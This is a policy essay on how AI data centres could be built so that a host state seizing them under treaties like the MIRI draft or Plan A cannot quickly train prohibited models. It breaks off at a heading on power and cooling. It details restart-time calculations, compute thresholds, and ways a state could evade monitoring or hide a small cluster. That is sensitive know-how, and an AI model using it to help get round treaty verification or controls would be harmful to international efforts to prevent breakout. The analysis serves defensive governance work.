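# Physical separation and facility-level denial measures against seizure of AI clusters

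## What an AI cluster is and how a host state could seize one

Physical denial measures are ways of building and running an AI data centre so that a state that seizes it cannot quickly use it. They include keeping essential parts at another site, leaving some machinery unassembled, and preparing to disable or destroy hardware on site. The idea comes from discussions of international agreements on AI. Several proposals would have states gather their AI chips into a limited number of monitored sites, because inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than thousands of small ones. But the state where a site is located, called the host state, has police and soldiers nearby and can change the law, while the other parties rely on inspectors and the treaty.

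Seizure here means the host state taking control of a site and its hardware in violation of the agreement that governs them. It is worrying because it could enable breakout, an attempt to build prohibited AI before other states can stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses "breakout" more narrowly, for an attempt to create superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) before anyone else can intervene. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit, treats consolidating chips, and disabling them if necessary, as defences against breakout. The published proposals do not appear to work out what denial would involve inside a particular building, so figures for a given site have to be estimates.

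### The parts of a cluster

The basic component of an AI cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Fast memory sits in the same package because slower access to data would leave the chip idle much of the time. Accelerators vary greatly in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Scher and colleagues put that capacity at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

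In Nvidia's current large systems, each compute tray, a flat metal drawer, holds four accelerators and two ordinary processors that load data and issue instructions. The tray also holds network adapters and cold plates, which are hollow metal blocks that carry liquid to remove heat. Eighteen compute trays slide into a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. Nine other trays hold switches that let any accelerator in the rack exchange data with any other at very high speed. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that the trays need. For many purposes, the rack's 72 accelerators work like one very large chip.

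The 2026 version of the rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has about 20.7 terabytes of accelerator memory and moves 260 terabytes a second between its accelerators, according to Nvidia. Its predecessor, the GB200 NVL72, has the same layout and is equivalent to about 180 H100s, while the newer rack is equivalent to roughly 640. Both equivalents are estimates from Nvidia's published speeds. The estimate for the newer rack uses the chip's speed on four-bit numbers, which favors recent designs, and the gain is smaller on 16-bit arithmetic.

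A cluster is a set of accelerators linked by fast networking so that they can work on one task. A single rack qualifies, but large training runs use hundreds or thousands of racks, which need a second network of switches and optical cable to connect them. The links matter as much as the chips because, in training, each accelerator does its own share of the work and must keep exchanging results with the rest. One slow connection can leave thousands of accelerators idle.

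Cooling and power equipment takes up most of the building. Pumps push coolant through the cold plates, heat exchangers transfer the heat to a second loop of water, and chillers or fans outside release it into the air. A rack of this kind can run for only moments without that flow. Power arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers step it down, switchgear routes it, batteries cover short interruptions and, at most sites, generators cover longer ones. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes, and newer racks draw more.

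A 100-megawatt site is large but no longer exceptional. If four-fifths of its power reaches the computing equipment, and networking and storage use a tenth of that, 72 megawatts remain for GB200 racks drawing 130 kilowatts each. By these numbers, the site holds about 550 racks and 40,000 accelerators, or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why agreements would gather chips together

The MIRI draft would stop the development of superintelligence by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. It prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits are of little use unless other states know where the chips are and what they are doing. Scher and colleagues argue that, with present chips, inspectors need physical access to be sure of this. They think security features built into the chips could eventually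 make centralisation unnecessary, and they use an estimate of two to five years for developing good ones.

The draft treaty's location rule applies to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s have. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must find all such clusters on its territory and move them to sites it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. A single GB200 NVL72 rack has about eleven times the threshold capacity. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building also exceed the threshold, with 24 chips in total. The rule still covers a cluster split into small pieces if fast links join them, and the draft separately forbids breaking up clusters to avoid the rule.

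The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibited one in two years. An owner of 16 chips can therefore do little harm in a useful time. Under the same assumptions about precision and efficiency, the 100-megawatt site above would pass the prohibited threshold in under three hours and reach a hundred times that amount in about twelve days. This estimate assumes that the cluster is in good working order and has a training program ready to run, which may well not be true of a newly seized one.

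Under the draft's consolidation rules, large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned, provided that they accept monitoring. Owners of small groups of chips may have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Each state files a register of the location, type, number and interconnections of its chips, renews it at least every 90 days, and gives 14 days' notice of a planned transfer. Sites must be open to physical inspection. The draft suggests one possible standard, that a team could reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If there are too many sites to monitor, the inspectorate can demand further consolidation.

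Concentrating the chips lets the other parties watch them and know what to disable if a state persists in violating the agreement. It also helps a government that decides to defect, because it no longer has to collect the hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving AI chips in existence may make breakout too quick to stop, whereas a state that had to rebuild after all chips and chip factories were decommissioned might need a decade or more. They still keep the chips, to preserve the use of existing AI, and rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement. Physical denial measures would be a middle option, keeping the hardware in service but making it slower to turn to a forbidden purpose.

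### Plan A and the question of where its data centres stand

A second proposal would deliberately place hardware where a rival can reach it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but states that it is not a best guess about the future. Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, so if the deal collapsed and the race resumed, it would run on far more hardware than before. To address this risk, *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each power can destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails.

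Accounts of the plan agree on the host countries but differ on how much hardware would go there. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips from the United States. According to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, only data centres built after the deal would go abroad, and this is one option that could accompany or replace kill switches controlled by the rival. Kokotajlo himself describes the aim as a return to roughly the computing power each country had before the deal, which fits the narrower version.

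The scenario's introduction states the principle of mutual destruction only in general terms, so the interview with a co-author is probably the better guide to how the plan is meant to work. In practice, the difference between the two versions would soon be small. Forethought cites the project's own projection that the stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. If so, chips from before the deal would make up a fifth of the total after one year and about 1 per cent after three, and nearly all the rest would count as "new". Forethought also notes that countries would keep as much computing power as they had before the deal in "cold storage", where it would not be under threat of destruction. Presumably much of that reserve would stay in its home country, where the government could seize it.

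Scott Alexander, another contributor, emphasises inspection in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Chips would move to licensed "whitesites" that both powers audit, and he reports an estimate that the parties could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Other countries would later join and receive data centres on their territory in return for following the rules. This would add host states, some of which would have had little part in designing the deal.

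Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states with their own interests. He adds that deliberately exposed sites can invite seizure, sabotage or a pre-emptive strike. One reader quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres sited there because Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this is an especially hard part of the problem as long as the economics work. He may be right about getting the sites built, but money alone does not ensure that a host would still respect the arrangement ten years later, with a large part of the world's computing power inside its borders.

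### Three kinds of seizure

**A host takes foreign-owned hardware.** This risk is specific to Plan A. Mongolia could take over American data centres, or Canada Chinese ones, for its own use or on behalf of a larger ally. The owner would know almost at once, since its staff would lose access, and it would have strong reason to make the hardware useless. Law offers some protection. *Can Mongolia Support a 100MW AI Data Center?* (Ritz, 2026) quotes a Mongolian draft law that would bar the authorities from inspecting or seizing a foreign data centre or suspending its operations, "except as provided for in international agreements". The exception would let treaty inspectors in. But parliament could repeal such a law, and a government willing to break an international agreement on superintelligence would probably break a domestic law too.

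**A government takes over sites at home and expels the inspectors.** Under the MIRI draft this would be the usual case, because each state consolidates chips within its own jurisdiction and the largest holders are the United States and China. North Korea did something similar with nuclear technology when it expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and restarted its Yongbyon reactor within months. Expelling inspectors would at least give the other parties a clear signal. Private ownership is a weak obstacle. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could consolidate chips using eminent domain, its power to force the sale of property for public purposes. Such a purchase would not be seizure, since it would serve the agreement, but it would remove an owner who might later refuse to cooperate with a seizure.

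**A host state could take control gradually through staffing and regulation.** It could require that its own citizens fill the operating jobs, make licences depend on a local partner, or insist on holding the administrators' passwords, citing security. Each step might be lawful and have a respectable purpose. The Mongolian bill that Ritz discusses already calls for foreign operators to enter a benefit-sharing agreement and for the state to organise at least three independent international internet gateways. Both are ordinary government aims, and both would give the state leverage. The cluster may never stop running during this kind of seizure, so restart time, the interval between seizure and useful work, could be close to zero. The seizure is also hard to date, which is a problem for any measure triggered by an alarm.

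The definition leaves out a related case, in which the owner violates the agreement and the host is not involved. Forethought worries that a power planning to defect might fly in troops to defend its own data centres abroad against destruction, and proposes that no country keep military forces near its sites or near the country that hosts them. Measures designed against the host would do much less against the owner, which already employs the people who know how everything works.

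### What the seizing state gains and what it may lack

On the first day the state gets buildings, cooling plant, a working grid connection and installed chips. Because the site is already running, the state does not have to wait for permits or power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, over 5 per cent of its total value, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to start a year sooner. The chips are worth more. At the price in the MIRI draft, about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, the estimated 100,000 H100-equivalents at such a site would cost some $3 billion, though newer accelerators give more computing power for the money. A state under export controls might be unable to buy them at all.

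Skilled staff are what a host state is least certain to gain by seizing a cluster. Technicians who maintain pumps and transformers are fairly easy to find, and many at a foreign-owned site would already be local people. Engineers who can keep tens of thousands of accelerators working on one training run are much scarcer and may work remotely from the owner's country. Researchers who know how to build a frontier model are scarcer still; Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to such research. A host without any of them would mainly have computing power to rent out, if anyone would deal with it.

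A host state that seizes a cluster will need spare parts, because components fail in normal use and the state may lose its suppliers. How soon it runs short depends on the stock at the site. A rule in the MIRI draft could unintentionally add to that stock. To prevent false write-offs, the draft counts broken and surplus accelerators as functional until the inspectorate has certified their destruction, so unused hardware may accumulate on site. The draft forbids salvaging parts without permission, but a state that has just expelled the inspectors would ignore that rule.

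Software and model weights are harder to generalise about. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. A foreign owner can store them in encrypted form, keep the keys in its own country and erase the copies in use when an alarm is raised. It can also withdraw the passwords and programs that run the cluster. But developers have openly released the weights of many capable models, and Scher and colleagues do not think that anyone could prevent their use. A host could use the seized computing power to train one of those models further.

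The two agreements differ sharply in how much software they would leave available to a state that seized a cluster. The MIRI draft restricts research on AI methods, so a state that seized a site some years into the treaty would have mostly old techniques, unless it had continued the research in secret. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, including those that the parties then decide are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a defector could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using the banned algorithms. The same applies to a host state as well as a great power, if it has people who can implement them.

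A government that takes over a domestic company's site with the operators still on shift may have almost all of these things. It can order the staff to stay, the company's passwords and weights are within its jurisdiction, and its own industry may make some of the spare parts. An owner can therefore deny use of the cluster by leaving mainly when the host is foreign. Only missing or unusable hardware, or something that another party holds abroad, could delay the owner's home government.

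## Setting the delay needed and estimating restart time

Denial measures do not have to keep a seized cluster idle for ever. They have to hold the seizing state back until other states can stop it, which gives a simple requirement:

*restart time + work time > response time*

Work time is how long the running cluster needs for the prohibited task, such as training a model above the agreed limit. Response time is how long other states need to detect the seizure, decide what to do and act. Even a site with no special measures has some restart time, because its new operators must gain control of the machines and test them. The delay that the measures must add is the response time minus both the work time and this ordinary restart time. All of these times are uncertain, so a cautious designer assumes that other governments will respond slowly and that the host will be quick and well prepared.

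### How long other states take to respond

Other states would notice an open seizure quickly. The MIRI draft provides for continuous verification at declared sites, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, and losing this monitoring would raise an alarm within hours. There would be no such alarm if the takeover were gradual, or if the state left the monitoring in place and falsified its results. Forethought thinks reliable detection would be very difficult against an adversary who can tamper with the verification equipment, and warns that several days could be too long. Under the draft, states that suspect a violation can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's Executive Council calling one. But the Council can only call an inspection by consensus, and its first members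 are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

The draft also requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before using force, but they set no deadline for the ruling. A state with credible evidence of a dangerous violation may also act alone, without waiting for the procedure to finish.

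Deciding whether to respond may be the slowest part of a government's response. Forethought worries about this more than any other difficulty with Plan A's threat of mutual destruction. A government that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own data centres too, and the economic harm would be immediate. A later president may also not share the fear of superintelligence that produced the deal.

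Except in emergencies, the draft puts sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council ahead of sabotage or military action. No state has had to respond to the seizure of an AI cluster, so the closest guide is the nuclear and weapons-inspection cases that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006, almost four years after the country expelled inspectors, and the weapons programme continued. The UN created a disarmament commission for Iraq in 1991, and the bombing campaign that followed Iraq's failure to comply began seven years later. Governments can act quickly once they have chosen force. In June 2025 American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel began its own attacks, although the dispute over Iran's programme was by then many years old.

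Cutting the electricity looks faster, but it may not work for long after a seizure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where the enforcement of AI agreements could break down, treats a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because the operator of a centralised site can cut power to every chip from a single point. Once the host has seized the site, it controls that point, so outsiders would have to attack the substation or the lines that feed it. The host could then repair them or bring in generators.

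Rough estimates for three possible responses are:

| Response | Detection | Decision | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency sabotage or strike | 1 day | 5 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| Sanctions first, then force | 5 days | 25 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Sanctions alone | 5 days | 25 days | a year or more | over a year |

The ten-day estimate assumes an open seizure, forces already in position and a government that decides within a week. The 90-day estimate allows for some initial doubt, a month of argument and inspection, and two months of sanctions before anyone uses force. Designing for 90 days seems more sensible, since the ten-day response requires leaders to act immediately and they have usually delayed. If states would only ever impose sanctions, physical delay could at best give the sanctions time to work.

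### Restart time and the critical path

A state that finds a part missing can try to recover it, buy another, substitute something else or do without. A competent state tries all of these at once, so the delay is the time taken by the fastest option that works. If a new pump takes a year to arrive but a local workshop can adapt an industrial pump in two weeks, removing the original causes a delay of two weeks. Estimates based only on suppliers' lead times will therefore often be too long. Doing without a part can be the fastest option, although the cluster may then run more slowly or only partially.

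The state can also work on several missing parts at the same time. If the tasks are independent, then:

*restart time = the longest task + integration and testing*

Integration and testing means joining the repaired systems, finding faults and showing that the cluster can sustain a training run. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks, including this stage. A measure that lengthens a task off that path adds no delay.

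Suppose that a host needs 21 days to replace the control software and bring in engineers, and 14 days for integration and testing. The owner could store some cooling parts elsewhere, which the host would need 30 days to replace, or the network switches, which would take 45. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show the method, and real lead times depend on the parts. They give:

| Parts stored elsewhere | Longest task | Integration and testing | Restart time | Added delay |
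|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 days (software and staff) | 14 days | 35 days | none |
| Cooling parts | 30 days (cooling) | 14 days | 44 days | 9 days |
| Network switches | 45 days (switches) | 14 days | 59 days | 24 days |
| Both | 45 days (switches) | 14 days | 59 days | 24 days |

Storing the cooling parts elsewhere adds nine days of delay if it is the only measure, but none if the switches are also missing. A designer who added the two replacement times would estimate the added delay at 75 days, when it is 24.

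Delays add up when one task has to wait for another. If the host could not tell which switches it needed until the racks were cool enough to run, the 45 days for the switches would start only on day 30, and the restart would move from day 59 to day 89. Extra integration and testing work also delays the restart by its full length, because that stage comes last. This is one reason to consider leaving a cluster partly unassembled.

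A measure that adds no days to the restart time can still be worth having as insurance. For example, the host may have hidden spare switches before the seizure. The restart time would then fall back to 35 days if only the switches were missing, but it would be 44 days if the cooling parts were missing too. The two measures give less protection if they share a weakness, such as an ally of the host making both kinds of part.

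Preparation can shorten every task in the calculation. A government planning a seizure can order parts, hire engineers and rehearse the restart before it expels anyone, so some of the work will be done before the response period begins. Analysts estimating restart time should assume such preparation unless inspectors have good reason to think they would notice it.

### Capacity over time

A host could move working parts into a few racks, improvise cooling for them and start training while it repairs the rest of the cluster. A curve therefore describes the recovery better than a single restart date. The curve shows how many H100-equivalents are working together on each day after the seizure, and the area under it up to a given day is the computation the host has done by then.

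The assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for their 16-chip threshold, 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation (half of peak speed), turn that area into training operations. Each H100-equivalent performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. The draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 11,600 H100-equivalent-days, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> takes about 1.16 million. At constant capacity, the times are:

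| Working capacity (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a 100-megawatt site) | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 180 (one GB200 rack) | 64 days | 18 years |

Consider again the site with both sets of parts missing and a full restart on day 59. Suppose the host gets 1,000 H100-equivalents running on day 25, which takes about six GB200 racks, then 10,000 on day 40 and the rest on day 59. It passes 10<sup>24</sup> operations around day 37, about three weeks before the official restart date. It reaches 10<sup>26</sup> around day 69, only two days sooner than if it had waited for the full cluster. The early part of the curve is therefore decisive for a low limit and almost irrelevant for a high one. (The estimate assumes that the host can save a partly trained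 model and continue on more machines, which is normal practice.)

With a 90-day response, even a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes only 12 days on the full cluster, so the restart must take the other 78. At the lower limit, the run is so short that the restart must take nearly all 90 days. If a restart ordinarily takes 35 days, the measures have to add about 43 days in the first case and 55 in the second. The measures at the example site add 24 days, which is too few in both cases.

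Work time would be longer if the host used the machines less efficiently. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, and an inexperienced crew might reach only 25 per cent utilisation, which would double the times in the table. Even then, the full cluster would finish 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 24 days. The calculation also covers only one successful run, leaving out failed attempts and the experiments that normally come first. These could take a host without experienced researchers much longer than the run itself, but a designer cannot assume that the host will lack such researchers.

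The draft would let the inspectorate restrict the bandwidth between chips, which is its one measure that would directly lengthen work time. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster links than running a finished model, so a cluster with slow cables could serve customers but would train very poorly. A state that seized the cluster would replace the cables, however, so the restriction would delay training only for as long as the replacement takes. Fast cables therefore count as another missing part in the restart calculation.

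The capacity a host can still use matters as much as the delay. A host that could use some of the hardware from the first day would need about 130 H100-equivalents, less than one GB200 rack, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations within 90 days. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> in that time, it would need about 12,900, or 13 per cent of the site. A measure that put 99 per cent of the hardware out of use would therefore prevent the larger run within 90 days but not the smaller one, which the remaining 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish in 12 days. The same applies to hardware that survives an attempt to destroy it.

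A small remnant is also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A host could move a few dozen racks to an ordinary industrial building while other states debated a strike on the original site. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the draft's limit in little more than a day.

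### How much training a dangerous model takes

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, leaving room for those algorithms to improve. A run above the limit would violate the agreement but might not produce a dangerous model. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is meant to represent one closer to the frontier, and that figure can be checked against recent disclosures.

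AI companies usually keep their training computation secret. In December 2026 Anthropic published data on its training trends in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and its co-founder Sam McCandlish commented on the computation involved. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report of his remarks. Many took "considerably less", according to Anthropic, as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post. According to the post, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

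So 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a fair round number for a frontier model of 2026, though too high for many of them. A model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> would occupy the 100,000 H100-equivalents for three and a half days instead of twelve. But McCandlish spoke only of "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, observes that the largest ones may have used more. He guesses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Claude Fable 5.0. A run of that size would take 35 days, or 70 with the slower 16-bit arithmetic that Nesov assumes. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a host without its methods would need more computation for an equally capable model.

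The work time for the full site could therefore plausibly range from a few days to a couple of months. At the upper end, 70 days of work and an ordinary restart of 35 days would total 105 days, longer than the 90-day response even without special measures. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the same company's smaller runs produced models near the frontier, and McCandlish himself argues that training computation is a poorer guide to capability than people had expected. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the example site would pass in 28 hours.

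### Better algorithms and stolen weights

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. If that rate continued, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take the full site four days to train after one year of progress and about ten hours after three.

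This adds at most 12 days to the delay needed, because work time at the full site was only 12 days. It has a far larger effect on how much capacity can be left usable. For the same model and 90-day response, the most that the host could have running from the first day without finishing in time falls from about 12,900 H100-equivalents to about 480 after three years. A measure that leaves a tenth of the cluster usable might therefore be enough at the start of an agreement but not three years later.

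Koopmanschap and Barten argue that control of monitored sites holds up well as computing needs fall, because the regime monitors every chip individually. This is persuasive while inspectors are present. After they leave, safety depends on how many chips the host can use, and the tolerable number shrinks as computing needs fall.

Progress may not be so steady. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could come with little warning. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the field, estimates that algorithmic progress, which depends partly on computing power for experiments, accounts for perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of overall AI progress. McCandlish expects the pace to increase as AI systems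 do more of the research.

The agreements would affect this rate in opposite ways. The MIRI draft's limits on research should slow the fall in work time, if they hold. Plan A's publication rule would spread each advance, so the plan relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to use the new algorithms. backslashN fears that the Anthropic figures undermine this approach, since smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan allows for. Similarly, less of a seized site's hardware would have to work before the published methods became useful.

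Stolen model weights shorten the work further, because the host can begin with a trained model. The MIRI draft addresses this with a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations on further training of models made before the agreement. A host with suitable weights could reach that limit in 17 minutes on the full site, 28 hours on 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about six days on a single GB200 rack. Fine-tuning of this size could remove safeguards or adapt a strong model to the host's purposes, but it would not turn a weak model into a superintelligence.

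The response also has a firm deadline because model weights can be copied. Forethought worries that a state expecting an attack would keep copying its newest weights and algorithmic discoveries to other locations, and so retain a decisive head start after losing its data centres. A strike even a day after the training run ends may destroy the cluster but leave the host with the weights it wanted.

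### When running a model is the prohibited work

The requirement so far assumes that training is the dangerous activity, but running an existing model, or inference, may be just as important. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing AIs could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, and they built their agreement mainly around training. They warned that more capable models would require controls on inference as well.

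That assumption has quickly become outdated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. On a separate test of reproducing research results, AI systems' success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent fifteen months later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that models have also begun to automate more of AI development itself. A host that obtained the weights of such a model could use it for AI research, cyberattacks or weapons design without training anything first.

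Cutting computing capacity slows this kind of research less than it slows a training run. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve AI software, would go about five times faster with ten times as much computing power. If the same relation held for a single site, cutting its capacity to a hundredth would make the research take about 25 times as long and a training run 100 times as long. The estimate concerns much larger amounts of hardware, so applying it to one site is speculative.

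Under Plan A the work could also become very fast. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the plan's growth in hardware would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Those figures assume access to far more than one site, but they suggest that if a state seized many sites at once, the work itself would give others almost no time to respond, so each site's restart time would have to cover the whole response.

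The critical path is also different for inference. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits easily in the memory of one modern rack. The host can run a separate copy on each rack, so it does not need the network that connects racks for training. Removing the switches between racks would then not delay inference, even if it delayed training.

If the host may already have capable weights, a designer should set work time to zero and measure restart time as the time until the first few racks are working. As a rough estimate, assuming competent staff and replacement software, those racks might be running after 20 days at a site without special measures. To outlast a 90-day response, denial measures would have to delay every rack by another 70 days.

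## Choosing which components to store apart

Separated storage means keeping parts that a cluster needs at another site or under another party's control. Stored parts can't be used, so the method only suits hardware that the agreement leaves idle some of the time. One example is reserve hardware. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and Plan A would keep a large stock of chips in cold storage. Another example is the fast network between racks at a site that may run finished models but needs permission to train new ones. The site could serve customers every day without this network and borrow the missing parts for each approved training run.

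### Four tests for a part

A component is worth storing separately if the cluster cannot run without it, the host cannot quickly make or buy a replacement, a crew can move it easily, and it survives repeated handling.

The first test has to hold for almost the whole cluster. Suppose the owner of the example 100-megawatt site stored 98 per cent of one type of part abroad and left the rest on site as spares. The host could install the spares and run 2,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about six days. The owner therefore has to store the spares off site too.

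Suppliers' lead times overstate the delay for a government that can requisition or adapt other equipment. Replacing software and staff at the example site already takes 21 days, so storing a part separately adds no delay if the host can replace it within that time.

Small parts cost little to ship and guard, but a host can also stockpile them in secret before a seizure. Handling damage matters most for parts that travel often. If each loan damages one part in 200 and the site borrows the parts for four training runs a year, it loses 2 per cent of them annually. That loss is tolerable for a cheap plug-in module but expensive for a tray holding four accelerators.

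### Accelerators and memory

The accelerators have no substitute and are very hard to buy. Nvidia designs most of them but depends on a few other companies to make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory inside the package. An ordinary buyer in 2026 might wait six to twelve months for a large order. A host under sanctions would probably get no accelerators within a year except by smuggling. All lead times in this section without a named source are estimates.

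The practical unit to move is the compute tray, which technicians can slide out of the rack after disconnecting it and draining the coolant. At roughly 30 kilograms each, the 9,900 trays at the example site would weigh about 300 tonnes, enough to fill three or four cargo flights. Keeping them abroad leaves the host with empty racks, which cannot train or run a model. The owner cannot use the trays while they are in storage either, so this only makes sense for reserve hardware.

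An accelerator's memory cannot be removed on its own. High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks of chips, which the manufacturer bonds to the same base as the processor through thousands of microscopic connections, and prying off a stack would ruin the package. Operators who want to store memory apart can therefore remove only storage drives or host memory, which is the working memory of the ordinary processors that feed data to the accelerators.

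Even host memory is not always removable. In a GB200 rack, the manufacturer solders it to the board. Servers with eight H100s use standard plug-in modules, typically about 32 per server, and cannot start without some of them, but ordinary servers everywhere use the same modules. A host country would need about 52,000 modules to restart 12,900 H100-equivalents, the capacity that could just complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. It could take them from two or three thousand servers in government and commercial data centres, and it would need fewer modules if it left some slots empty.

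The newer Vera Rubin racks use a module that few other machines take, which makes it a better candidate for separate storage. A rack holds 288 of them, which fit in a suitcase or two. A state with an electronics industry could probably copy the module in six to ten weeks, since it carries the same type of low-power memory chip as a phone. The small size also helps a host government planning a seizure. It could hide 5,800 modules in a single storeroom, enough for about 20 racks, which provide 12,900 H100-equivalents.

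The memory shortage of 2026 lengthens the wait for anyone who has to buy memory. The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make most of the world's ordinary memory, and they have prioritised AI products. A large order might take three to nine months. A host that can take memory from other computers doesn't have to wait, so the shortage would mainly slow a host that needed the special modules or had few data centres of its own. The shortage also makes lost or damaged modules more expensive for the owner to replace, and gives thieves more reason to rob the store.

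Storage drives, from makers such as Samsung, Kioxia and Micron, are the easiest of these parts to replace. The trays can start up over a network, and drives from ordinary computers can meet the remaining storage needs, so removing the originals delays use of the cluster by only days. An owner may still want to remove the drives because they can hold model weights, training data and the programs that run the cluster.

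### Switches, cables and transceivers

Only Nvidia makes the chips for the switch trays inside each rack, and an ordinary buyer might wait as long for them as for new accelerators. The trays slide out easily, and the example site has about 5,000 of them. The copper cables that connect them to the compute trays are much less suitable for separate storage. Each rack has more than 5,000 cables. Amphenol and other suppliers pack them into large cartridges with finely aligned connectors, and a single bent contact can break a link.

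The network between racks uses switches from Nvidia and from companies such as Arista and Cisco. Its longer links run through optical transceivers, finger-sized modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. The example site might have 100,000 of them, weighing about 15 tonnes in total. A technician can unplug one in seconds, and the connectors typically last fifty to a hundred insertions, which is ample for a few training runs a year. Dust on the optical surfaces is the main hazard.

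Transceivers are suitable for separate storage at a site that normally runs finished models. Replacing them through an ordinary order might take three to nine months. But two of the largest makers, InnoLight and Eoptolink, are Chinese, so removing transceivers from a site in China would achieve little, and removing them from an American site in Mongolia would work only if China refused to supply more.

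### Power and cooling equipment

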